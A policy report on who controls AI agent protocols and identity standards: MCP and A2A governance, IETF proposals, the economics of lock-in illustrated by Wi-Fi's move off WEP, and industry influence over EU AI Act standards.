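Engineers at a fairly small number of AI and software companies write MCP and A2A, the two best-known agent protocols, and no formal standards body can veto either one. Much of the IETF's work on agents in 2026 has come from different companies, mostly ones that build or run networks. The IETF can reject their proposals, but it can't withdraw a protocol that people already use.

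### How MCP and A2A left their companies

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, along with free software for building on it. Google published A2A in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic kept MCP until December 2025, when it handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had already accepted Anthropic's design and built it into their products, so the handover mostly protected them in case Anthropic later changed its mind about keeping MCP open.

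Membership dues pay for the foundation. At launch its top-tier members were AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cloudflare is in the line of business that Anthropic warned NIST about. The foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but not on what goes into MCP.

MCP kept its own process for technical decisions when it moved. Anyone can propose a change in public, but a maintainer has to sponsor it and a group of core maintainers decides. Lead maintainers can veto any decision, and at the handover they were the engineers who had created MCP at Anthropic. Maintainers serve as individuals and no company has a reserved seat, which resembles the IETF's rule. But an IETF participant who loses an argument can appeal to people outside the working group, whereas MCP's lead maintainers make the final decision on its design.

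A2A spreads control more widely. By late 2025 its steering committee had one seat each for AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Google therefore can't decide alone, but all eight companies sell agents or software that works with them.

MCP gained most of its security features after release. The first version had no standard way to control access to a tool on another company's server. A March 2025 revision added OAuth, but it expected each tool server to issue its own access tokens. Aaron Parecki, an OAuth specialist at Okta, was among those who objected that companies already had login systems for this. In June the maintainers separated issuing tokens from running a tool server. They also required an agent to name the server that a token is for, so that a malicious server can't reuse the token elsewhere. Okta stood to gain from the separation, but the advice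 was good and came within weeks, while there were still few servers to change.

### What network companies proposed to the IETF

In January 2026, engineers on an IETF mailing list were discussing a charter for work on agent communication. Raggett (2026) told a W3C list that they expected to base their design on existing protocols such as A2A. By summer, the proposers on the same IETF list instead wanted a new protocol that would sit underneath MCP and A2A, plus a framework to show how all the parts fit together. Four days before the IETF met to discuss this, Yao, Liu and Krishnan (2026) argued in *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* that current agent protocols lack the foundations for resilient use across the whole internet.

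The meeting, called "agentproto", was a "birds of a feather" session held in Vienna on 23 July. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether a topic deserves a working group. According to the IETF's slides, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), the presenters came from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba. Alibaba also develops AI models, but the other four mainly sell or run networks, and the proposed layer would sit close to the part of the internet they know best.

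Their main example was a business trip. A user has asked an agent to book it, and several other agents are working on the parts when the user interrupts with "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach the right agent, perhaps through two others, and overtake whatever else is in transit. The presenters argued that existing protocols can't do this. HTTP handles each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. WebSocket keeps a connection open but can't prioritize one message or shut down only part of the exchange. The new "session" layer would track which messages, files and calls belong to which task.

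The chairs then asked for a show of hands on eight questions. These are the results in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026):

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
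| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Will you help write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

People wanted the group by three to one but rejected its scope by about the same margin. They could do both because the question on the slide was whether to form a group with a charter "based on" the draft, which left room to rewrite it. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia also pointed out that some people may have voted "not correct" when they meant "not complete".

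The last row is the most worrying for the proposers, because an agent protocol has no effect unless someone builds it. The chairs added that question during the session, and only 110 people answered it, so 42 is less discouraging than it first appears. Still, more than three times as many people offered to work on the documents as offered to implement them.

None of these counts binds the IETF. The chairs must confirm any consensus on the mailing list, where people who were not in the room can object, and the Internet Engineering Steering Group decides whether to approve a charter. A show of hands also favours whoever sends the most people. The IETF's attendance list has 368 names, including 31 from Huawei, 18 from Cisco and 16 from China Mobile. Two people gave Anthropic as their employer and one gave OpenAI. Even if all 65 people from Huawei, Cisco and China Mobile had voted yes, the others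 would still have favoured a working group by 89 to 51. Some of Cisco's engineers were openly sceptical, so the three companies' effect on the count was probably smaller.

### Why rebuild on a new layer?

Santosh Pallagatti of Zscaler, a network security company, asked why users of MCP and A2A, which already handle sessions and context at scale, would "re-plumb" onto something new from the IETF. Parisa Foroughi of Nokia added that A2A already has an identifier that agents share when they work towards the same goal. MCP was moving even further from the proposal. Maxwell Gerber of Twilio noted that its next version would remove sessions, so that each request stands on its own.

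Others doubted that this was a job for a protocol. Richard Barnes of Cisco observed that none of the internet's standard protocols for web pages, email or remote login lets users pause and resume. The programs that use those protocols handle it themselves. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare asked why agents couldn't do the same.

Suhas Nandakumar of Cisco made the best argument for the other side. Dozens of agent frameworks each send messages in their own way, so developers have to write custom code to connect each pair. Connecting twelve frameworks this way means writing code for 66 pairs, while a shared format would need only twelve adapters. Jonathan Rosenberg of Five9, which sells call-centre software, took MCP's difficulties with sessions as evidence that somebody needed to solve the problem properly.

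Both of those answers explain why a common layer would be useful, but not why a company whose agents already work would go to the trouble of installing one. To reduce the work involved, Ted Hardie, an experienced IETF participant, suggested that the group define how agents pass context to one another across company boundaries and leave MCP and A2A in place. Brian Trammell of Google similarly proposed that it define what a context identifier means, so that A2A could adopt the definition. This would be a much smaller job, but it would require the consent of MCP's and A2A's maintainers. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that someone from MCP had submitted an edit to the charter, which suggests some cooperation.

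Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin preferred to wait until others had built a working example and then look for gaps. Agents that pass work along a chain also have to pass on permissions, and Farrell knew of no demonstration that anyone could do this safely. His approach is sensible engineering, but it would let whoever builds the first working example largely decide the design.

Co-chair Orie Steele compiled the draft IETF minutes with Anthropic's Claude from human notes, the chat log and the slides, and some names may need correcting. The meeting ended with plans for a new mailing list and more work on the charter. By October another IETF group had listed agentproto among the groups it would coordinate with, which suggests the proposal was still active but doesn't show whether the IETF had formally approved it. The "atp" group on the IETF's November agenda works on Authenticated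 Transfer, the protocol behind the social network Bluesky, and is not agentproto's successor.

### DAWN and the search for agents

Work on discovery has gone further. Before a program can use an agent, it has to learn that the agent exists, where to reach it and which protocol it uses. A proposal called DAWN, short for Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities, had its own session two days before agentproto.

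The proposal got a rough reception, according to notes from the IETF (2026). Eric Rescorla, an independent engineer, asked what would happen if someone wanted an agent that translates French into English. Searching the whole internet for one seemed implausible to him, and finding a named agent inside a company seemed too easy to need a new group. Hardie advised the proposers to look at what companies already publish about their agents and make those formats work together. Éric Vyncke, the IETF manager responsible for the session, feared that the group would "boil the ocean". But APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026) reported enough support to continue.

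The proposers then cut the plan down. A version that the IETF circulated in August, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), had already dropped "workloads" from the name. The charter that the IETF approved by 22 October covers three situations:

- finding the agents on a local network, such as those in a shop;
- finding the agents that an employer makes available to its staff;
- finding a known organisation's agents over the public internet, if the two sides already have a trust relationship.

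DAWN's scope excludes searching the wider internet, ranking agents, managing their identities and judging whether they deserve trust. IETF participants therefore refused most of the proposal and approved the rest. They could do this fairly easily because nobody had deployed it yet.

The remaining work still matters commercially because the group will consider building on the domain name system (DNS). That would suit GoDaddy, which asked NIST to tie agents' identities to domain names. Steven Mih, who builds agent software, had objected in July that many agents have no domain name and might become second-class citizens. The charter leaves the choice of mechanism open but rules out work on identity, so even a DNS-based design would give GoDaddy only part of what it wanted.

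As of August, the group planned to submit its protocol for approval in December 2027, three years after Anthropic published MCP. Developers will need some way to find agents in the meantime.

### The agent authentication draft

DAWN leaves agents' identities to others, as agentproto did. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco, who had requested the agentproto session, expected the IETF's OAuth group to handle questions about what an agent is allowed to do. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) may be the most complete answer so far. Its six co-authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. All six attended the agentproto session, but none presented.

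Kasselman and colleagues propose no new protocol. They treat an agent as a "workload", which simply means a running program, and combine standards that companies already use for other programs. Suppose an employee asks an agent to move a meeting:

1. When the agent starts, a service checks where and how it is running. It then issues a short-lived credential, tied to a private key that the agent holds.
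2. The agent sends the employee to the company's login page, where the employee approves access to the calendar.
3. The agent proves its own identity with the credential and receives an OAuth token. One field of the token names the agent and another names the employee.
4. The calendar service checks the token. If the service consists of several smaller programs, it exchanges the token for one that covers only this request, so a thief who finds it in a log can't use it to move a different meeting.
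5. If the company suspends the agent later, a warning goes to every service that has subscribed to such warnings, and those services must stop accepting the old tokens.

Step 3 answers one of the questions NIST asked the public in February, whether a log should record the employee, the agent or both. Kasselman and colleagues want both. They also say that an employee's click on "OK" in the agent's own window should not count as permission until the company's login server has confirmed it, for example through a notification on the employee's phone. Otherwise, a compromised agent could claim that its user had agreed. But they concede that the standard they suggest for this works poorly when an agent needs approval halfway through a task.

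Their choice of standards overlaps with the list in NIST's February concept paper, but the emphasis differs.

| Standard | NIST's list, February | Kasselman and colleagues, June |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Listed, with its extensions | The basis for all permissions |
| SPIFFE | Listed | One accepted way to identify an agent |
| OpenID Connect | Listed | Used to find login servers and pass on a user's identity |
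| MCP | Listed first | An example of how an agent can ask its user to confirm something |
| SCIM and Next Generation Access Control | Listed | Not among the core standards |
| WIMSE, the IETF's work on identifying programs across systems | Not listed | The main way to identify an agent |
| OpenID Shared Signals | Not listed | Warns services that access should end |

NIST's list and the draft therefore both include OAuth and SPIFFE. The list focuses more on managing accounts and access rules inside a company, while the draft concentrates on proving which program is calling and cutting it off quickly. Kasselman and colleagues call the whole arrangement an "Agent Identity Management System", and NIST used the plural of that phrase in the title of its October post on design principles. People in this field have used the term "identity management systems" for decades, so NIST could easily have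 arrived at the phrase independently.

The draft suits its co-authors' employers. Okta and Ping Identity sell login systems, and Defakto Security sells identities for workloads. A company that followed the draft would need both. But the standards are open, and the advice is hard to fault. Kasselman and colleagues reject fixed API keys, for instance, because anyone who copies a key can use it, and keys often stay valid for years.

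An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and something has to turn "sort out my travel" into a list of permissions. The draft's bigger weakness is that Kasselman and colleagues put that step out of scope. An agent could therefore follow the whole procedure and still work out coworkers' salaries from documents it was allowed to read, as in Anthropic's example.

Rival approaches are also appearing. Dick Hardt, who took over as editor of OAuth 2.0 in 2012, has a newer design called AAuth, which lets an agent carry a "mission" through many interactions. At the agentproto session, Kathleen Moriarty, a security specialist, said people had found OAuth a poor fit for agents. Okta and OpenAI staff have signed a draft that assumes OAuth does suit them, so the OAuth group may face another long argument.

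The draft has little formal weight for now. No working group had adopted the June version, and its co-authors intend it only as an informational document. It was due to expire on 3 December 2026 unless they posted a new version.

### Work that no group has taken

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, sees less direct duplication between the two bodies' AI work than people might expect. Dividing the work this way saves effort, but it can also leave problems that no group covers. Naveed Ihsanullah of Identity Digital, a domain name company, raised one such problem at the agentproto session: an investigator may need to know who was responsible for an agent a year later, after its sessions have ended and its credentials have expired. Agentproto left identity to the WIMSE and OAuth groups, but their credentials are designed for use while a program is running.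 DAWN has ruled the subject out.

Kasselman and colleagues partly fill this gap by requiring logs that nobody can secretly alter. But those logs have to name a user only if the agent is acting for one. An agent acting on its own behalf would leave its identifier but perhaps no person's name. This could happen without any vendor pushing for it, just because each group kept its scope small, which is otherwise good practice.

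### Who could stop a poor design?

MCP's lead maintainers can veto proposals. Outsiders can propose alternatives, and the OAuth episode of 2025 shows that they can succeed. Companies can also decline to build a feature into their products, which may be the stronger check, since a feature that the main AI developers ignore is of little use. The eight companies on A2A's committee can argue with each other, but they might all like a feature that suits software companies and is bad for their customers, who have no seat.

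The IETF has more ways to refuse, such as rejecting a charter or rewriting a draft, but they apply only to its own documents. The agentproto chairs told attendees that the group could coordinate with MCP and A2A but "cannot direct" them. Existing MCP connections would keep working even if the IETF declared the protocol badly designed.

NIST is more likely to recommend MCP with conditions than to leave it out of its guide on agent identity. It did so in August, when it repeated MCP's warning against asking users for passwords. NIST could justify leaving MCP out by citing Circular A-119, the federal policy on standards. Under the circular, bodies that write voluntary consensus standards should have a balance of interests and an appeals process, and the veto held by MCP's lead maintainers fits poorly with that. But the policy also lets agencies use other standards, and a guide that omitted the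 protocol most of its readers use would not be very practical.

Some refusals can still have an effect after a protocol is widely used, because its maintainers can still change it. A2A's maintainers made changes in version 1.0 that broke existing software. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, they removed the label that identified each type of message and renamed every status, so that "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". Every program that reads A2A messages needed an update. If maintainers can impose that much work for a tidier format, they could do it to fix a serious security flaw. Some companies will be slow to update, however, and their agents will keep the flaw until they do.

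But only the maintainers could make that change. Outsiders have influence mainly when they control something the protocol needs. MCP depends on OAuth and on the login systems that Okta, Microsoft and others run, so the people responsible for those had leverage when they asked for a redesign. Agentproto's supporters can only try to persuade the maintainers, because MCP doesn't depend on an IETF session layer. An IETF refusal would therefore matter most for permissions and identity, where the IETF already controls the underlying standard.

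## How could an early agent standard lock in one design?

A protocol usually becomes more useful to a company as other companies adopt it. An early design can therefore keep its lead over a safer one that arrives later, even if everyone would be better off with the later one. The history of Wi-Fi suggests that people eventually abandon a bad security design, but slowly enough for it to do a lot of damage.

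### Why early users matter so much

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and people may drive on either side of the road. Drivers use both sides at first, but once one side gets well ahead by chance, it becomes much safer and the remaining drivers join it. A dog running into the road might have determined which side won, and that side need not be the better one.

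Arthur's formal model has two kinds of buyers, who choose one after another in random order. One kind naturally prefers design A and the other prefers B, but both designs become more valuable as more people use them. A buyer who prefers B will still choose A if

(users of A − users of B) × value of each extra user > value of B − value of A

where the values on the right are what each design is worth to that buyer on its own. At first, A's lead rises and falls with whoever happens to choose next. Eventually one design gets so far ahead that even people who would rather have the other one choose it, and from then on its lead only grows.

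Suppose ten firms each need a protocol for their agents. Design A is worth 5 to each firm, and the safer design B is worth 8. Every other firm on the same design adds 1, because it is one more company to exchange work with. B is still in testing when the first four firms have to choose, so all four take A. The fifth firm gets 5 + 4 = 9 from A and 8 from B, so it also takes A. The rest follow, and all ten end up with 5 + 9 = 14 each. If they had all chosen B, they would have had 8 + 9 = 17 each.

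Leaving A is now difficult, even though nobody made a foolish choice. Suppose the firms can switch for free, one at a time. The table shows what each firm gets when it decides.

| Firm | If it stays on A | If it moves to B |
|---|---|---|
| First to decide | 14 | 8 |
| Second | 13 | 9 |
| Third | 12 | 10 |
| Fourth | 11 | 11 |
| Fifth | 10 | 12 |
| Tenth | 5 | 17 |

The first three firms would lose by moving, so no firm goes first. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, call this "excess inertia" and explain that early adopters of a new standard bear most of the cost of temporary incompatibility. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo such an outcome. In the example, a subsidy of 3 for each firm that moved would not persuade any firm to go first.

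Farrell and Klemperer (2006) point out in *Coordination and Lock-In* that early adopters also have too much say in which design wins, because their choices constrain everyone who comes later. The first people to connect agents to tools were mostly software developers trying things out. They presumably cared less about access control than a hospital that adopts the same protocol two years later.

### What a public commitment or a bridge would change

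If NIST committed to B before any firm had chosen, and federal agencies promised to buy only products that used it, each firm could expect the others to choose B, and all ten would probably get 17.

The same announcement would achieve much less after four firms had adopted A. If those four can't move, the other six would get 8 + 5 = 13 each from B, less than the 14 they would get from A, so they would do better to ignore NIST. If NIST committed to B after only two firms had adopted A, the announcement would still work, because the other eight would get 15 each. But the two early firms would get only 6 each, and the total for all ten would be 132, compared with 140 if everyone used A. Farrell and Saloner call this opposite danger "excess momentum", in which newcomers rush to a new standard and leave existing users stranded.

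A late commitment therefore works only if the early firms switch too. Each firm gains 3 if all ten use B instead of A, so the first four would switch willingly if it cost them less than 3 each and they trusted the others to choose B. If switching cost them 5 each, the total gain of 30 would still exceed the total cost of 20, but somebody would have to compensate the four.

A bridge is software that lets users of one design exchange work with users of the other. Suppose it works imperfectly, so that each firm on the other design adds 0.5 to a firm's value instead of 1. With four firms on A, the fifth now gets 8 + 2 = 10 from B and only 9 from A, so it chooses B, and so do the remaining five. The six firms on B then get 15 each, and the four on A get 11. A firm on A could raise its value to 15.5 by moving to B, so it has a good reason to switch if switching is reasonably cheap. The fifth firm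 chooses B as long as the bridge makes each firm on A worth more than 0.25 to a firm on B.

The arithmetic doesn't account for a security problem. If firms on B accept credentials from a firm on A, an attacker may only need to break A to get into firms on B as well.

### How Wi-Fi left WEP

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was the first encryption for Wi-Fi. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) included it in the original Wi-Fi standard in 1997. In 2001 cryptographers published a flaw that let an attacker who recorded enough traffic work out the key.

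Most existing devices could not run a proper replacement, so in October 2002 the industry announced a stopgap called WPA, which used new encryption designed to work on the old hardware. The full replacement, WPA2, uses AES, and the IEEE approved the standard behind it in June 2004. After the flaw became public, it took three years to agree on a good design, and buyers then had to install it.

The retailer TJX took too long to replace WEP, an early Wi-Fi security standard, with its successor, WPA. Intruders got into its systems in July 2005, and TJX believes they came in through the Wi-Fi networks of two American stores, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Report of an Investigation into the Security, Collection and Retention of Personal Information* (2007). The intrusion affected an estimated 45 million payment cards. TJX was still using WEP when the intruders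 got in, and decided to install WPA only at the end of September. eWeek reported that the IEEE had recommended the change in June 2003 and that TJX did not finish it until January 2007, the month it disclosed the breach. The Canadian investigators concluded that TJX had failed to convert "within a reasonable period of time", according to Datamation's *WLAN Security Blamed for TJX Payment Card Breach*, though other factors also contributed to the breach.

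Banks, card companies and the police also had to spend money after the breach, so TJX did not bear the full cost of staying with WEP. The ten firms in the example have no customers who could suffer in this way. If they did, the loss from ending up on A would be more than 3 per firm.

WEP was already ten years old in 2007, when NIST's guide *Establishing Wireless Robust Security Networks* required federal agencies to use the AES-based mode. The guide warned that organisations might have to replace equipment, and told agencies with older devices to add other protection, such as an encrypted tunnel. It also defined a "robust" network as one that allows only the new kinds of connection, so a network that still let in WEP devices did not qualify.

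WEP then faded gradually. In the early 2010s, about a decade after instructions for breaking it became public, the security company Sophos found it on 19% of 106,874 London networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Broken WEP WiFi Encryption Still Operational in Large Numbers*. By 2016, Kaspersky Lab found it on 2.7% of 31 million hotspots worldwide, according to ISPreview (2016). In August 2022, Malone, Murphy and Duffy still found it on 22 of the 13,570 networks they surveyed for *Wi-Fi Deployment in Dublin*. These surveys covered different places and kinds of network, so they give only a rough idea of the rate of decline.

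The reason was probably mostly what economists call switching costs, rather than Arthur's mechanism. A household gains little from using the same encryption as strangers across the city. It stays with WEP because a new router costs money, or because nobody has thought about it. A company can switch without waiting for anyone else, as TJX eventually did. Agent protocols are easier to replace in one respect, since they are software. But a company can't change its agents' credentials on its own if other companies' systems have to accept them, so the first firm to move is more likely to lose out.

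### How often do bad designs win?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that proven cases of lock-in to an inferior design are rare. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) examines the most famous supposed case, the QWERTY keyboard, which is said to have beaten the faster Dvorak layout only because it came first. They found that the best-known trial in Dvorak's favour was poorly controlled and that August Dvorak may have helped run it. A government test in 1956 found no benefit in retraining typists. In later work, they argued that a bad outcome shows a market failure only if people could have recognised a better one and reached it at a reasonable cost.

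WEP probably fails that test as well. It had no standardised rival in 1997, and people switched once they had an alternative. Farrell and Klemperer, who take lock-in seriously, also write that lock-in is "seldom absolute".

Liebowitz and Margolis add that the owner of a better design can profit by paying people to adopt it. In the invented example, B's owner could start the move by paying the first three firms slightly more than 6, 4 and 2, or about 12 in total. The change is worth 30 to the ten firms, and the owner could recover the money later by charging for B.

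This is a good argument, but it works less well for agent protocols. If B is an open standard that anyone can use for free, its developers have no obvious way to recover their 12. Buyers may also be unable to see that B is safer. A typist can time herself on two keyboards, but a company usually learns that its access controls are weak only after an attack. If the ten firms can't tell that B is worth 8, they have no reason to pay more or wait for it.

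### Who would gain from an identity standard?

Wallsten and Lam doubt that any one company could capture NIST's work on agents as a whole. The companies that responded to NIST sell models, login systems, cloud services, monitoring tools and isolation software, and Wallsten and Lam see no layer concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the framework. They worry more about the choice of an identity architecture, because several respondents want NIST to build on their own approach. Other firms would have to build to the one NIST chose, and the winning firm "gains a durable advantage". They say certification schemes or a compulsory enforcement layer could have the same effect, and that keeping the guidance voluntary would not prevent it.

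Competition within a layer gives NIST better protection against locking in one design than a variety of layers does. A company that sells isolation software doesn't compete with one that sells logins, so it has little reason to contest the format of a login credential. The identity layer has some competition, because OAuth extensions, verifiable credentials and domain names all have commercial supporters.

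How long the winner's advantage would last depends on what it controls. If NIST recommended GoDaddy's naming service, GoDaddy could sell names for as long as agents needed them. If NIST recommended an OAuth extension Okta's engineers had helped write, anyone could build it, and Okta would mainly benefit from having a product ready before its rivals. That might be worth a lot of money, but competitors could catch up in a year or two. Okta's advantage would last longer if customers came to rely on features only its product offered.

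Wallsten and Lam want NIST to consider directly whether agent standards will harm competition, though they don't predict that they will. That request is reasonable. Their employer, the Technology Policy Institute, describes its work as "independent, rigorous research" in *Our Mission*. That statement doesn't cover the institute's funding, so anyone worried about a conflict of interest would need to check its donors. The institute also holds that government should intervene in technology markets only when they fail, and a warning about the side effects of a NIST standard fits that view.

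ACT, the App Association, raised a related concern about small developers. According to Wallsten and Lam, it warned NIST against assuming that every company has the capacity of the largest cloud providers. If a guideline required everyone who runs agents to have a person watching them day and night, each company would need at least four full-time employees to cover the 168 hours in a week. Google could easily afford that, but a company of five people would have to stop running agents or break the rule.

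ACT presents itself as the voice of thousands of developers, but much of its money has come from Apple. Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers* reports that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's estimated $9 million in sponsorship revenue in 2020. The Star's *Apple flexes muscle as quiet power behind app developer group* (2022) describes Apple's share of ACT's funding as the "vast majority". Both articles draw on reporting by Bloomberg. Four former employees told Bloomberg that Apple, which is not a member, played a dominant part in shaping ACT's policy positions. These reports are several years old, and the balance may have changed. Apple could still benefit from ACT's advice, since rules designed around the biggest cloud companies would suit Amazon, Google and Microsoft better than Apple. But fixed costs fall harder on small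 firms regardless of who funds ACT.

### Acting too early or too late

NIST can't keep the choice of design open just by waiting, because companies keep adopting whatever exists. MCP's maintainers could redesign its access controls quickly in 2025 because there were still few servers, and the same change would have been much harder with more of them.

Waiting also leaves websites without a good way to handle legitimate agents. Two industry coalitions told NIST that existing bot-detection systems are designed to block automated programs and can't confirm that a person has authorised one, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. They want standards that bind an agent to the person who authorised it. In the meantime, a website can block every agent or let in any agent that has its user's password. Accepting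 passwords from agents could easily become the de facto standard, since it already works and needs no new software.

But if NIST acts early, it has less evidence. Suppose, in the invented example, that NIST thinks B is equally likely to be worth 8 or, because of a hidden flaw, only 2. If it commits to B at once, the firms get 17 or 11 each, an average of 14, which is the same as with A. Now suppose NIST can run a test to find out B's value. If only one firm has adopted A when the test shows that B is worth 8, the other nine can still choose B, and the total rises from 140 to 149 even if the first firm stays with A. If four firms have already adopted A, the result comes too late, because the other six now do better by joining them.

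Waiting therefore makes sense for the parts of agent identity where NIST can learn faster than companies commit to a design. Companies are still trying very different ways for one agent to delegate work to another, so NIST probably has time for a year of testing before it recommends a design. But OAuth tokens are already used almost everywhere, so a delay there would mostly leave known weaknesses in place. NIST would do better to recommend improvements now, such as tokens tied to a key.

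### Ways to keep the choice open

NIST could state a requirement as an outcome and let vendors choose the design. For instance, it could require every service to refuse an agent within one minute of a user canceling that agent's permission. It could then accept any product that passes a test. TechNet asked for guidance that describes results, and CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, wanted "flexibility for different safety approaches".

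NIST's Wi-Fi guide contains a useful precedent for excluding weak designs through a general rule. Federal agencies had to use government-approved encryption algorithms for all kinds of systems. Only the AES-based Wi-Fi mode was built on one, so the rule excluded both WEP and its temporary replacement. But such a rule works only if someone can test for compliance. A requirement for "appropriate oversight" is too vague to test and would allow every design, including the bad ones. Requirements about outcomes also won't give companies a shared credential on their own, because two products can pass the same test and still be unable to work together.

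Accepting several designs avoids betting on one but gives up some of the benefit of sharing. If five of the ten invented firms used A and five used B, with no bridge, the A firms would get 9 each and the B firms 12. The average of 10.5 is well below the 14 they would all get from A. Wi-Fi has had this problem with logins. Its newer security system supports dozens of login methods, which lets it fit into almost any organisation's network. NIST warned that many of these methods did not meet Wi-Fi's security requirements and that a poor choice "could seriously weaken" the network, so it told organisations to use one particular method whenever possible.

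Allowing several designs is therefore safer if each has to meet a minimum standard and they can work together. NIST could accept both OAuth tokens and verifiable credentials if each identified the agent, the person who authorised it and the credential's expiry time, in a form the other system could read. Farrell and Klemperer favour public policy that promotes compatibility, partly because dominant firms often make more money without it. So the vendors with the most customers may be the least eager to make their systems compatible.

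A set review date would help with the problem of who moves first. If NIST announced that it would stop recommending a design after three years unless the design passed a new review, companies could plan to switch at the same time, and buyers would know not to sign ten-year contracts. But reviewers can renew the existing design. The US government reviewed DES about every five years and, with no replacement ready, reaffirmed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993 despite its short key. A review of an agent standard would have more force if NIST had already tested a second design, much as NTRU gave NIST a fallback while it negotiated over Kyber's patents.

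## Which safeguards keep vendors from controlling a standard?

Control of a standard is most valuable when following the standard brings a legal advantage, as it does under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. CEN and CENELEC, two associations of Europe's national standards bodies, write the Act's standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. Once the European Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, an authority that disagrees then has to prove its case. Companies may comply in other ways, but they lose that protection, so most will probably use the standards.

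In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, and wanted them in 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first standard, which sets out how a company should manage the quality of its AI systems. It was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Standards for the other nine areas were to follow. EU lawmakers postponed the duties that the standards support to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, partly because the standards were late.

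None of the ten requests is specifically about agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which it defines largely by their intended use. An agent that screens job applicants would therefore fall under the standards, while one that arranges meetings usually would not.

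### Who sits on the committee?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other members' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 55% worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24), while 23 worked for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil society groups.

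The Commission put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the business share could have been anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the missing 57 people were. Consultants may well be easier to find on LinkedIn than civil servants, because they look for clients there, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

The committee's secretariat didn't answer the campaigners' request for a list, but the European Commission responded to the count. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* of January 2025, the Commission acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more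 than half of the experts. The full results are on a platform that only participants can open.

Both counts could be right if many consultants described themselves as independent. The business share of the campaigners' list falls from 55% to 38% without its 24 consultants. Some consultants are no doubt independent, but insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay others to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Nobody can settle this without knowing who the consultants' clients are.

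It is also hard to tell from a headcount who does the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people really follow the drafts and at most five write them. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. An anonymous expert recalled hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for a European consumer organisation, described the same thing on a smaller scale.

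National committees matter because national bodies cast the votes. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, puts the corporate share of AI committees at 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. These figures are more reliable than the one for JTC 21 because these countries publish their committees' membership.

### What taking part costs

An expert who wants to join JTC 21 usually pays a membership fee to a national body and covers travel and hotels. The time required is a bigger burden than the money. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that attending the meetings and collecting her members' feedback was a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents. A multinational can spread this work over several employees and join in every country where it has an office.

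Small companies have the same difficulty. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) also report an imbalance of participation and influence in *Making digital regulation work*, and warn that the standards could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian runs an AI testing company and Jäck works for an institute linked to a venture capital firm, so the complaint also comes from people with ties to business.

The EU pays four organisations to represent groups that would otherwise struggle to attend. These are the average yearly grants the European Commission reports. They cover all the organisations' work on standards, not only AI.

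| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average yearly grant | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

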